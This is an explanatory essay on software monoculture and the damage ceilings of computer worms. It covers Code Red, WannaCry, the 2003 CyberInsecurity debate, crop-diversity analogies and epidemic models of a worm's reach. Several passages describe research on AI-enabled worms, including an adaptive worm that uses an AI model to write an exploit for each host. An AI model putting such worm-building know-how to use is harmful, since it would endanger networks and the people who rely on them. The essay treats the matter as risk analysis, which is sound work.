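# Software monoculture, host diversity and the limits on how far a computer worm can spread

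## Worms, vulnerabilities and the idea of a damage ceiling

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network, without a person having to start it on each one. A well-known example is WannaCry, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days in May 2017. A worm can enter only machines that have a weakness it can exploit. Security researchers have argued since the early 2000s that one worm can therefore get into nearly all machines if they run the same software, and that varied software puts a ceiling on the damage because any single worm runs out of machines it can enter. AI systems that find weaknesses and write attacks on their own have now put that ceiling in question.

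### The basic terms, in one office

A hypothetical accountancy office has 40 machines on its network: 24 Windows laptops, ten Macs, two Linux servers, three printers and a door camera. Each is a host, meaning a networked machine that an attacker could infect. The Windows laptops all run a file-sharing service with a programming mistake that lets a stranger on the network take control of the laptop. That mistake is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw or weak setting that lets an outsider make a host do what its owner did not intend. If the two servers still had their default passwords, that would be a vulnerability too.

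An exploit is a working method of using a particular vulnerability. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate jobs that need different skills. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is a zero-day, and no patch (an update that removes the flaw) exists for it. Once the maker finds out, it takes time to write the patch, and users take more time to install it, partly from neglect and partly from caution. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes organisations that let patches pile up, test them as a group and then install them all at once, because an untested update carries its own risks. In the office, say, six of the 24 laptops have the patch and 18 do not.

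One of those 18 laptops picks up a worm on a hotel network and is brought back to work. The worm tries every host it can find, but it can enter only the other unpatched laptops. Its vulnerable share, the fraction of all hosts that its exploits can enter, is 18 out of 40, or 45%. Its reach, the fraction it actually infects, can be lower. If three of the vulnerable laptops are switched off that week, the worm reaches 15 of 40.

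A worm's payload is whatever it does apart from spreading. It may encrypt files for ransom, erase them, or do nothing. Among the worms that Weaver and colleagues surveyed in 2003, a missing or broken payload was by far the most common kind. A bug in the spreading code usually keeps a worm from spreading, but a worm with a bug in its payload still spreads, and its traffic alone can clog a network.

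Some authors, including Halstead and Righetti, also count as worms the programs that spread by email around 2000 and needed someone to open an attachment. The argument about software variety applies most cleanly to worms that need no click, because infection then depends on the host and not on the person using it.

### Attacks that cost effort per victim, and attacks that copy themselves

Most intrusions do not copy themselves, so someone who wants the files of many offices has to break into each one. If that takes two working days per office, a year's work yields perhaps 125 offices, and doubling the number means doubling the hours or hiring help. The total harm is the attacker's available labor, divided by the labor per victim, times the harm per victim. Skill reduces the labor each victim requires but does not eliminate it.

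An attacker who uses a worm pays for the exploit and the first infection. Infected hosts then spread the worm at almost no cost to the attacker, so the attacker's budget no longer limits the damage. The limit is the number of hosts the worm can enter times the harm on each. Those hosts are the 18 laptops in the office and, outside it, every unpatched copy of the same service that the worm can contact. In return for this scale, the attacker gives up flexibility. Expert teams could tailor an attack to one target, but this took so much time that they saved it for valuable ones, whereas worms spread widely but could infect only hosts vulnerable to the exploits they were released with. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe this as the historical trade-off in the economics of attack.

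In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, worried about robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology, and above all that individuals and small groups could come to use them. "A bomb is blown up only once", Joy wrote, but one self-copying robot can become many. Joy thought copying inside computer networks was a much smaller danger, which at worst disables a machine or takes down a network. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) treated it as more serious, and counted an attack that cascades from machine to machine as one of only two kinds that could threaten a whole society, the other being a strike on a unique and indispensable computer.

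The distinction matters a lot to anyone who expects powerful AI to become widely available. Working from a small survey, Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million hobbyist hackers worldwide and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals. The more capable classes are smaller, with 100 to 1,000 well-resourced criminal, terrorist and espionage groups, 10 to 50 capable states, and about five top states. The survey also asked how likely it is that, within a year, at least one member of each class would be willing to release a worm that destroys or encrypts data, if able to. For the hobbyists, Halstead, Righetti, the median security expert and the median forecaster all gave answers above 89%. For the top states, the answers ranged from 1% to 35%. Part of that gap is due to the size of the classes, since a larger group is more likely to include someone willing, but it still means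 that willing attackers are easiest to find in the least skilled class.

To get from such figures to a risk, Halstead and Righetti multiply each class's capability by its willingness to get *pᵢ*, the chance that class *i* carries out a major worm attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then

P(at least one attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*),

that is, one minus the chance that every class fails or abstains. The same reasoning works for individuals. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take *p* as one in 10,000. Fifty attackers then produce a success with probability 0.5%, and 10,000 attackers with probability 63%. Real attackers are not independent, because one leaked exploit helps all of them at once, but the effect of numbers is plain enough.

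A 63% chance of one success is more serious if the attack copies itself. When an attacker has to work for each victim, a success means that some offices lose their files, which is bad but fairly ordinary. A single success by a self-copying attack may do all the possible damage, even after thousands of failed attempts. The same worry is more familiar from biology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signers of a June 2026 open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons.

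### Reach, speed and harm per host

A damage ceiling is an upper limit on the harm that one attack can do, however skilled or determined the attacker. For a worm, the ceiling is roughly the number of hosts it can enter multiplied by the most harm it can do to each. Whether a ceiling is reassuring depends on the threshold for catastrophe. A risk estimate that Axios cites sets that threshold at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, while California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses $1 billion in economic harm. A worm that could never do more than $10 billion in damage could exceed the SB 53 figure but not the $100 billion one.

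How many hosts a worm reaches, how fast it spreads and how much harm each infection does can vary independently, but discussions of worms often conflate them.

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted a simple epidemic model to Code Red, a 2001 worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software. Early on, each infected server found about 1.8 new victims an hour, and growth slowed as the supply of uninfected vulnerable servers ran out. In the model, a higher infection rate makes the worm finish spreading sooner but doesn't change the total number of servers infected. In roughly 12 hours, the real worm infected about 360,000 of the estimated ten million servers running the software. According to Weaver and colleagues, the evidence suggests that these were essentially all the vulnerable servers reachable from the public internet. They estimated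 that a worm with a faster way of searching for targets could have infected them in under 15 minutes. Nobody could have organised a response in that time, but with the same exploit the total would still have been near 360,000.

A worm's speed and the number of hosts it can infect partly depend on each other. A slow worm leaves people time to patch, which reduces the number of hosts it can still infect. A worm that guesses addresses spreads at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable hosts, because more of its guesses find one. So varied software should slow such a worm as well as limit how many hosts it can infect.

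The harm to each infected host depends on the worm's payload and on what the host is used for. EternalRocks, another 2017 worm, used seven hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency, while WannaCry used two. By that measure EternalRocks was more formidable, but it had no destructive payload, and Halstead and Righetti recount that its developer shut it down within a few weeks, after press attention. A count of infected hosts also doesn't show how important each host is. In the office, losing 18 laptops might mean a bad week, but losing the one server that holds every client's tax records might mean closing the firm.

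### The diversity argument in four premises

The claim that varied software creates a damage ceiling is mainly a claim about reach. It rests on four premises.

1. An exploit works only on hosts that have the matching vulnerability.
2. No vulnerability is present in nearly all hosts.
3. Each further exploit costs scarce skill and time.
4. Defenders respond before the attacker can add many more exploits.

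Therefore the reach of any one worm stays well below the whole population of hosts.

Premises 1 and 2 alone limit the spread of a worm only if it has a single exploit. A worm can carry several, which together make up its attack repertoire. In the office example, an exploit for the Windows flaw lets the worm infect 18 hosts. Adding one that works on all ten Macs raises the total to 28, and adding another for the printers raises it to 31. The conclusion therefore also depends on premises 3 and 4, which keep the repertoire small.

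Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but the match between worm and host has to be closer than one might expect. Code Red II, a separate worm released a few weeks after Code Red, used the same flaw in the same Microsoft product. Staniford and colleagues note that it took over hosts running Windows 2000 but crashed those running Windows NT. The crashed hosts did not spread the worm, so the difference between two versions of Windows limited its reach, although the owners of those hosts still had an outage.

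Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how software is distributed, and steady pressures work against it. Weaver and colleagues list ease of administration, commonly taught skills and monopoly as reasons computing drifts towards monoculture, a population in which so many hosts share a vulnerability that one exploit can spread through most of them. However, the Code Red worm infected fewer than 4% of the hosts that ran the software it targeted, so a flaw in a popular product need not be exploitable in most copies of it.

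The best-documented example of premise 3 is the exploit behind WannaCry. According to press reports, analysts at the National Security Agency spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code to use it. Halstead and Righetti call exploits like this one "elite", meaning that they need no click, give the attacker at least administrator-level control, and work on more than ten million systems. They think the difficulty of making such exploits is the main thing that now keeps less skilled attackers from launching major worms. Building the rest of a worm is not trivial either, and even WannaCry's state-backed programmers made numerous errors in that part.

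Premise 4 requires defenders to close old holes faster than attackers open new ones. It does not require them to stop a worm in progress, which they often cannot do. Staniford and colleagues calculated that a worm launched with a complete list of its targets could infect all of them in tens of seconds, too quickly for any human response, but even that worm could infect only the share of hosts vulnerable to it. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, after an 11-day pause, it spread at about 0.7 new victims per server per hour instead of 1.8. This suggests that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in between, which is a respectable response but not a fast one. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used, and still found plenty of unpatched hosts. To the extent that the premise has held, it is largely because attackers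 were also slow to develop new exploits.

Those who think AI weakens the damage ceiling dispute premises 3 and 4. One argument concerns the use of AI before a worm's release. Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. The worm in their model doesn't change after release, so AI affects who can build one and how often. A second argument concerns adaptive worms, which use an AI model to work out an attack for each host instead of carrying a fixed set of attacks. Guan and colleagues built one and ran it on an isolated test network. They argue that it removes the need for a person to tailor each attack, and that such a worm could turn a newly published flaw into a working exploit within days, sooner than many organisations install patches.

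Neither version contradicts premise 1, because an adaptive worm also needs a flaw in each host it attacks. Premise 2 is more open to question because it concerns a single flaw that nearly all hosts share. If a worm can use a different flaw on every host, the relevant figure is the number of hosts with any usable flaw.

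## What counts as a monoculture

Whether nearly all hosts can share one flaw depends partly on what makes two hosts alike. That question became a public dispute in the autumn of 2003, when Geer and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered whole societies. The idea was already a few years old. Strassmann had compared Windows with the Irish potato crop in *the pernicious characteristics of monocultures*, and Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" in computing, in 1997.

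The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that published the 2003 report, had an interest in the matter. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003) described it as closely associated with most of Microsoft's major competitors. The security firm AtStake, which did business with Microsoft, fired Geer as its chief technology officer over the report. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part in the firing, according to eWeek's *security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*.

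### Why spare machines do not help

In the report, Geer and colleagues were mainly concerned about cascade failure, in which each compromised computer goes on to attack others. They thought the Nimda and Slammer worms had spread so quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities, so an attack that worked on one would work on almost any other.

Engineers usually guard against failure by keeping a spare. Suppose a hospital's database server breaks down on one day in a thousand, and the hospital buys a second of the same kind. If the faults are independent, both will be down on about one day in a million. But a worm that can enter the first server can also enter the second, so adding identical servers gives no protection against it. A spare helps against the worm only if the worm's exploit fails on it. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted organisations to run more than one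 operating system, much as a farmer plants more than one crop.

In 2003 there was little sign of that on desktop computers. The report cites two research firms: IDC, which put Windows at 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat.com, which put Windows' market share above 97%. The IDC figure counts sales, not machines in use, and neither figure shows much about servers. In *monocultures are for potatoes, not computers*, a reply to Strassmann on Microsoft's behalf, Lipner and Schmidt had already made the point that Microsoft did not dominate the servers and network equipment that carry the internet.

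Geer and colleagues blamed lock-in for the Windows monoculture on the desktop. People who exchanged Microsoft Office documents with others needed Office, and Office tied them to Windows. Most of the proposed remedies were meant to make switching easier. Microsoft would have to publish the interfaces of Windows and Office, and regulators might forbid it to release Office for Windows until equally good versions for Linux and the Mac were out. Users would be able to sue when a security flaw harmed them. Geer and colleagues thought splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company would be nearly useless, because it would create two monopolies. Their bluntest proposal was to cap any operating system at 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in a government. They believed this would eliminate the monoculture risk, but they gave no calculation behind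 the 50%.

### Identical machines or shared flaws

The security specialist Marcus Ranum replied to those who feared a monoculture: "There is no 'monoculture' here. My system isn't just Windows". Geer (2004) quotes the passage at length in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*. Ranum's machine also had its own patch level, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus signatures, and he would speak of a monoculture only if every machine matched in all of these. Ranum (2005), in *MJR on Linux/OSS*, still called the whole concept "ridiculous".

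Microsoft's people made similar arguments. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that computers varied in their defences, such as antivirus software and firewalls, and were alike in their interfaces, where uniformity saves work. Lipner and Schmidt had pointed to the lively competition among makers of firewalls and virus scanners. The best evidence for this view came from Blaster, a worm that attacked Windows in August 2003. RedMonk observed that organisations with firewalls on each machine as well as at the edge of the network suffered relatively little damage, and that the available patch protected those that had installed it against the flaw Blaster exploited.

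Geer answered that Ranum was confusing monoculture with cloning. Geer defined monoculture as "going above a critical threshold of common vulnerability", which machines can do even if they differ in many other ways. Geer was partly responsible for the confusion. A few months earlier, in the exchange with Aucsmith, Geer had written that attacks spread most easily when all platforms are exactly alike, and had named the "identicality" of Windows machines as part of the danger. Still, the 2004 threshold definition is better, because a worm can spread through a single flaw that the machines share.

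Ranum's argument shows that a product's market share is not the same as the share of machines that are vulnerable. A 97% share for Windows does not mean that a given exploit works on 97% of desktops, just as Code Red's exploit did not work on most copies of its target software. Geer's argument shows that variety alone does not protect hosts, because differences in browser settings or screen savers don't matter if the flaw is in the file-sharing service. Neither Ranum nor Geer had measurements of how many hosts typically share a flaw, or of how many must share one for it to be dangerous.

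Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues tried to supply the second number in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*. They simulated a network of 12,000 nodes, made 1% of them vulnerable, let an attack spread through those, and counted the nodes that lost their connection to the rest. They repeated this with 2%, and so on up to 100%. The number of cut-off nodes rose steadily until 43% of the network was vulnerable, then jumped almost vertically. When they made the best-connected nodes vulnerable first, the jump came at around 17%. Geer later cited the 43% figure and added that there was practically no chance of a cascade at security conferences, where perhaps 30% of the laptops were Macs and 35% ran Linux.

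I would not lean on that number, and neither would its makers, who warn against treating their results as hard figures.

Gorman (2004) recounts in *Diversity as defense* that the first runs put the threshold at 23–24%, before the team found a flaw in its code. The simulation measures when the rest of the network falls apart, not how many hosts a worm infects. Taken at face value, the 43% figure would mean that the report's 50% cap is too high.

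Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, raised a related difficulty in a 2004 debate with Geer. According to eWeek, he noted that Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic had affected the whole network's performance. If so few machines could do that, Charney said, the world would need millions of operating systems. This is a fair objection to any single threshold, since the share of machines with a common flaw that counts as dangerous depends on the harm being considered. It does not refute the claim that a worm can infect more hosts when more hosts share the flaw.

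Other writers, including Schneider and Lala (2009), define a monoculture as a large fraction of computers running the same software. (Fred Schneider is a Cornell computer scientist, not the Bruce Schneier who co-wrote the 2003 report.) This definition has a practical advantage, because one can count copies of a program before any attack, but nobody can count the hosts that share an undiscovered flaw. Geer admitted this in 2004 when he said that one may recognise the threshold only after crossing it. However, hosts running the same software do not always share a usable flaw, and a flaw can also be common to hosts that run different software.

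### Patches, protocols and passwords

Two machines can belong to the same monoculture for one exploit but not for another. If one Windows laptop in the hypothetical office has the latest patch and another does not, Ranum is right that they differ against a worm that uses the patched flaw. Both are equally exposed to a zero-day, because no patch for it exists. Geer pointed out that every global outbreak up to 2004 had used a publicly known vulnerability, so firms that had patched in time could learn little from that experience about attacks on unknown ones.

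Patching also varies, and in 2003 some of the most important machines were among those likely to keep old flaws. By mid-September Microsoft had issued 39 patches that year, about one every six days. Geer and colleagues wrote that the mass of ordinary users did not keep up because they did not understand the patches, while operators of critical infrastructure fell behind because they could not risk an update that might break something. Firewalls at the edge of a network are an even weaker form of difference, because they leave the flaw in place and a laptop infected at a hotel can bring the worm inside when it returns.

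Shared protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data, are harder to classify. RedMonk called protocols a necessary monoculture and remarked that it would be difficult to describe the web without HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites share. Geer rejected that use of the word, arguing that if TCP, the protocol under most internet traffic, were a monoculture, and monocultures are bad, it would be hard to explain why anything still works. Sommerfeld (2003), in *Monoculture*, distinguishes protocols from the programs that implement them because most exploitable problems come from mistakes in the programs, and separately written programs tend to contain different mistakes.

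Systems that share a protocol may also share the code that implements it, as in Geer's own example. Attackers had recently hit hosts through SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. SNMP relies on a notation so complicated that, by Geer's account, virtually the whole world depended on a single program to process it. A flaw may also lie in a protocol's rules, in which case every program that follows them correctly has it. *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a flooding attack on TCP, which software diversity does not prevent. That attack overwhelms a server without giving the attacker control of it, so a worm could not use it to break in. A protocol with separate implementations is thus usually not a monoculture in Geer's sense, but someone has to check that the implementations really are separate.

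Suppose the printers and the door camera in the office come from different makers and run different software, but have the same factory password. They form a monoculture by Geer's definition, because one method gets an attacker into all of them, but not by Schneider and Lala's. Geer's definition classifies this case correctly. As this example shows, buying from several makers can leave the vulnerable share unchanged.

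Uniform software can even make machines less vulnerable. The US Air Force planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop machines, and in October 2007 a workshop of specialists discussed whether this was wise. Fred Schneider and Ken Birman (2008) report the outcome in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. They distinguish programming errors, which the software's maker introduces, from configuration errors, which the owner or administrator introduces. A factory password that nobody changed is best described as a configuration error. Experts can work out one safe configuration and copy it to every machine, but if each machine has its own, somebody will probably get one wrong. Schneider and Birman advised the Air Force to go ahead, and then to add artificial variety to the software as a defence against programming errors. The advice depends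 on the participants being right that configuration errors were the overwhelming source of vulnerability, and they had no data on this. Birman and Schneider (2009) later argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that the usual view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads".

An attacker can also make different machines alike. Geer imagines a worm with ten exploits spreading through a mixed population. Each victim may have had only one of the ten flaws, but the worm leaves the same back door, a hidden entrance for later use, on all of them. The infected machines are then a monoculture to anyone who knows about the back door.

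### A co-author's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier returned to the argument in 2010 with *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, his half of an exchange with Ranum. Schneier restates the case for diversity and then finds three flaws in it.

The first is more or less Ranum's objection. Two computers with the same operating system have different patches, antivirus programs and configurations, and they are behind different firewalls. Schneier's evidence is the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, or between 0.1% and 1%. Storm is an imperfect example because it spread largely through email that people had to act on, so the low figure partly reflects what people did rather than how their machines differed. This is still a large concession from Schneier, who co-wrote a report that had inferred common vulnerability from market share.

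The second flaw Schneier sees in the argument is that it understates the cost of diversity. Running half Windows and half Linux would cost more than running one system, though not twice as much, because some of the expertise overlaps. In eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Schneier had already called monoculture cheaper, but also less secure. By 2010 Schneier had revised the judgement on security, writing that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert administrators. Continental Airlines had faced this choice after Slammer disrupted its operations in 2003. Its director of information security told eWeek that diversifying would have meant paying for specialised staff in each computing environment, and that the airline made the decision on economic grounds.

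The third flaw is that two operating systems provide very little diversity. Schneier compares them with the hundreds of varieties of potato that South American farmers grow, and thinks two is little better than one. A mixed network may even be less secure, because an attacker can get in through its weakest part. The Air Force workshop raised the same worry about networks whose machines trust one another, where any compromised machine helps the attacker get into the rest.

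This last flaw combines two questions that have different answers. Running two systems makes a particular company easier to break into, because the attacker has two sets of flaws to choose from. But an even split between two systems hinders an attacker who has a single exploit and wants to infect as many hosts as possible, because it halves the number within reach. The 2003 report was about this second kind of attacker, against whom two systems are much better than one, at least until a second exploit appears.

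Schneier still considers monoculture dangerous and diversity important, but thinks that protecting the infrastructure that already exists matters more. Some uniformity is unavoidable because machines need common standards to talk to each other, and using different implementations of a standard gives good but incomplete protection. Schneier thinks computer networks are more like birds, which lay a few eggs and guard them, than lobsters, which lay thousands and ignore them.

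### Potatoes, corn and rice

Nearly everyone in this debate cites the Irish potato famine. The blight arrived in Ireland in 1845, in unusually cool, moist weather that suited it, and about 1.1 million people died of hunger and related disease. Schneier writes that the Irish planted only one variety of potato, while Strassmann says one or two. Strassmann adds that almost half the population lived almost entirely on potatoes, which is a separate problem from the lack of variety among them. Genetic uniformity helps explain why the crop failed so widely, but so many people starved because they had little else to eat. The same distinction applies to worms, where how far a worm spreads is a separate question from how much harm it does.

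Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* reports that in 1970 more than 70% of American farmers grew the same high-yield variety of corn, and that a blight to which it was especially vulnerable destroyed more than 15% of the corn in North America. The loss was serious, but well below the share of farmers growing the variety. As with Windows, the share of a population belonging to one type does not by itself predict how much of the population an epidemic will destroy.

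Neither episode is an experiment, because nobody planted a varied crop alongside for comparison. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) reports such a comparison. Farmers in Yunnan, in southwest China, planted mixtures of rice varieties in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and the researchers kept plots of single varieties as controls. Varieties susceptible to rice blast, the crop's major disease, had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more when they grew among resistant varieties than when they grew alone. The resistant plants protected their neighbours, which were still as susceptible as before. Epidemiologists call this effect herd immunity, and Geer wanted it for computers.

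Reduced disease may not explain all of the yield gain. ECHOcommunity, an agricultural development network, notes that the taller susceptible plants may also have caught more light in the mixtures. When farmers in Sichuan province tried mixtures in 2001, a drought kept blast low, yet yields were still 0.5 to 1 ton per hectare higher than with hybrid rice alone, according to Rice Today. The disease figure is the relevant one here, but some of the combinations the researchers tested failed to control blast. Two seasons are also too few to show whether the fungus would eventually have adapted to the mixtures that worked. Geer accepts that pathogens eventually get around imperfect defences.

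So the crop data support the limited claim that mixing vulnerable and resistant members of a population can slow an attack and protect even the vulnerable ones. The effect may be weaker on the internet. In a field, a resistant rice plant stands between two susceptible ones, but on the internet, as Geer says, every host is in close quarters with every other. Mixing still slows a worm that guesses addresses, but not one that has a list of vulnerable hosts.

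Lipner and Schmidt point out that a software maker can change millions of machines after an attack begins, whereas a farmer cannot alter a potato already in the ground. They prefer to compare computers to fleets of trucks or aircraft. Aucsmith also observes that an airline standardises its aircraft to save money, rather than collecting as many types as it can in case one has a design defect. The comparison is sound on costs, but it leaves out the attacker, since nobody is searching an airliner's design for a defect that would bring down every copy at once.

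Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, distinguishes security from ordinary reliability by whether the threat responds to the defence. Different designs help against random, independent faults, which do not respond to them, but an intelligent adversary adapts and can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. Attackers also choose their targets. *Risks of Monoculture* suggests that this makes the case for diversity stronger in computing than in biology, because a popular system attracts attackers who want spectacular results. Popularity is not the only attraction, though. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* counters that the Apache web server ran more sites than Microsoft's and had not suffered comparable worms.

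Geer replies that intent matters less than it seems to. Evolution needs variation and selection, and the outcome is the same whether a blind process or a virus writer does the selecting. On this view, the net effect of an intelligent opponent is "merely to compress time".

That is true, but defenders need time to respond. A plant breeder may have years to find a resistant variety before a disease adapts, and the diversity argument for computers likewise assumes that defenders can close old holes before attackers open many new ones. An attacker who adapts in days leaves little time for either. Attackers also have an advantage besides speed, because they can prepare in private. A pathogen has to survive in the open at every stage of its evolution, where its hosts can adapt to it, but a person can buy a copy of each operating system, develop an exploit for each, and release nothing until all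 of them work. In Geer's best example, the gut bacterium *E. coli*, perhaps 1% of the cells are mutants, so no single unforeseen threat kills them all. This is a good defence against a threat that cannot study the mutants in advance. Diversity still makes an attack harder for someone who can study the targets, because each additional kind of system requires about one more exploit.

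## How the vulnerable share sets a worm's reach

Geer's definition of a monoculture depends on a critical threshold of common vulnerability, but he had no formula for that threshold. Since the 1920s, epidemiologists have had a formula for how many people must be immune before a disease stops spreading, and it applies to worms with little change.

### From contacts to reach

Suppose each infected host contacts *b* hosts a day, chosen at random from all hosts. Owners clean infected hosts at a rate *g*, so an infection lasts 1/*g* days on average. Cleaning includes patching, so a cleaned host cannot catch the worm again. If *b* is 10 and *g* is 1, an infected host makes about ten contacts before its owner cleans it.

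A contact spreads the worm only if the other host is vulnerable, and only a share *f* of hosts is. Early in the outbreak, one infected host therefore infects on average

*R* = *bf*/*g*

others. This is the reproduction number. If it is above 1, the outbreak can grow. If it is 1 or less, the worm dies out after a few infections.

Later on, more and more contacts land on hosts that already have the worm or have recovered from it. Let *z* be the share of vulnerable hosts that ever catch it. To find *z*, pick one vulnerable host and count the contacts it receives during the whole outbreak. Out of *N* hosts, *fzN* catch the worm. Each of those makes *b*/*g* contacts, and each contact has a chance of 1/*N* of landing on the chosen host. That comes to *fzb*/*g* contacts on average, which is *Rz*. When contacts are random and average *Rz*, the chance of receiving none at all is exp(−*Rz*). The hosts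 that receive none are the ones that escape, so

*z* = 1 − exp(−*Rz*),

and the worm's reach is *fz*. No simple formula gives *z*, but one can guess a value, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result until it stops changing.

Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, derives the same equation for human disease and extends it to include vaccination. If a share *v* of people is immune, *R* falls to (1 − *v*) times its original value. A host without the flaw is like a vaccinated person, so *f* equals 1 − *v*.

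The table gives results for a worm that makes ten contacts per infected host and, in the last column, for one that makes a thousand.

| Vulnerable share *f* | *R* at *b*/*g* = 10 | Share of vulnerable hosts infected, *z* | Reach, *fz* | Reach at *b*/*g* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% | 49.7% | 50% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 89.3% | 22.3% | 25% |
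| 15% | 1.5 | 58.3% | 8.7% | 15% |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Cutting the vulnerable share from 100% to 50% reduces the slower worm's reach by little more than half, because almost every vulnerable host still gets infected. As the share falls further, herd immunity protects more of the vulnerable hosts, as in the rice fields. About a tenth of them escape at 25% and more than two-fifths at 15%, and at 10% there is no outbreak.

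In the model, diversity also slows a worm. Early on, the number of infected hosts grows at a rate of *bf* − *g*. With *b* at 10 and *g* at 1, that number doubles every 1.8 hours if all hosts are vulnerable, every 4.2 hours if half are, and every 11 hours if a quarter are.

Even above the threshold, a worm can die out early by chance if owners clean the first few infected hosts before those hosts pass it on. Under a common assumption about how much the length of infections varies, Britton puts the chance of this at 1/*R* for an outbreak that starts from one case. Of 10,000 simulated epidemics among 1,000 individuals with *R* = 1.5, 67.8% died out early, close to the predicted 66.7%. The rest clustered around 583 infections, the number given by the equation for *z*. Defenders can't rely on this kind of luck, because an attacker can start from several hosts at once. At *R* = 2.5, the chance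 of dying out early is 40% for a worm released on one host, but about 0.01% for a worm released on ten.

### Fast worms and the 50% rule

For the worm that makes a thousand contacts, the threshold is a vulnerable share of 0.1%. If 1% of hosts are vulnerable, *R* is 10 and the worm infects nearly all of those hosts. No realistic amount of diversity prevents an outbreak of such a worm. Diversity only caps the worm's reach at *f*.

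Code Red seems to have been of this kind. The rates that Staniford and colleagues fitted to it give a rough estimate of *R*. The initial rate of 1.8 new victims an hour is about 43 a day, which is *bf*. The rate fell to 0.7 an hour over the 11-day pause, as one would expect if owners had fixed about 8% of the remaining vulnerable servers each day. Dividing 43 by 0.08 gives an *R* of about 500. Owners might have worked faster if the worm had been active in those days, but even ten times faster would leave *R* at about 50. For diversity alone to bring *R* down from 500 to 1, there would have to have been about 700 vulnerable servers instead of 360,000.

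In this model, the 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed halves the risk from a single exploit, reducing a worm's reach from nearly all hosts to 49.7% for the slower worm and 50% for the faster one. The cap would prevent outbreaks altogether only for worms that contact no more than two hosts per infection. There is no threshold at 50%, since a fast worm reaches 40% of hosts under a 40% cap and 60% under a 60% cap. An exploit rarely works on every copy of a system, so the vulnerable share would usually be below the cap.

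Preventing outbreaks of the slower worm would require capping each operating system's share at 10%, which means at least ten operating systems with no exploitable flaw in common. Gorman saw the same difficulty with the mistaken early threshold of 23–24%. Gorman wrote that nobody could enforce a rule holding every vendor to 23% of the market, so even a thriving competitive market would remain exposed and action against Microsoft would accomplish little.

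### Average loss and worst loss

The epidemic model assumes that an exploit exists. Before an attack, nobody knows which platform will turn out to have the flaw, so choosing between one platform and two partly means choosing between different risks.

Suppose a platform has a 10% chance of falling to a worm in a given year, and every host running it is lost when it does. If all hosts run this platform, the expected loss is 10% of hosts, and so is the chance of losing them all. If the hosts are split evenly between two platforms, each with the same 10% chance, the expected loss is still 10%. But if the two platforms fall independently, the chance of losing every host drops to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and the chance of losing at least half of them rises to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

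So the second platform makes total loss ten times less likely but some loss nearly twice as likely. If losing all hosts were exactly twice as bad as losing half of them, the two arrangements would be equally good. Two platforms are better if total loss is much worse than that, for instance because nobody would have a working machine left to repair the others. They are worse for a firm that keeps the same secret on every machine, since losing any machine gives the secret away. A damage ceiling concerns the largest possible loss, so the drop in the chance of total loss from 10% to 1% is what matters there.

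It is also the most fragile number, because it assumes that the platforms fail independently. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* bases its model on the fact that different products can share vulnerabilities. Suppose each platform still has a 10% chance of being compromised, but part of that chance comes from a component that both contain. A flaw in that component compromises both platforms, while their other flaws remain independent.

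| Chance that the common component fails | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing something |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The expected loss is 10% of hosts in every row. A common flaw with a chance of only 1% nearly doubles the chance of losing every host, because two independent failures in the same year are so rare. A common flaw with a 5% chance removes roughly half of the improvement.

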